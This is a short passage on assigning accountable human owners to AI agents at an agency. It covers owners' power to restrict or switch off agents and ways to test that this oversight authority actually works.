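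The agency still has to answer to the client in every case, and it may have a claim against the vendor if the software was faulty.

Dividing responsibility this way lets everyone blame someone else. Wiles told Dunham that every agent should therefore have an owner who is responsible for what it does. The owner doesn't have to review each report, but needs the power to change the agent's permissions, reduce its workload and switch it off. At the agency, the owner would probably be the account manager's boss.

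Naming an owner on a chart doesn't prove that they have the power to reject an agent's drafts or pause it. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that most organisations have an AI policy but no evidence that the authority it describes is real. Records of rejected drafts and paused agents can provide some evidence. A year without rejections might mean that the agent is excellent, so the agency should compare those records with how often reviewers catch planted errors. It could also ask the owner to pause the agent one Friday afternoon, then see how long the pause takes and whether anyone overrules the decision.
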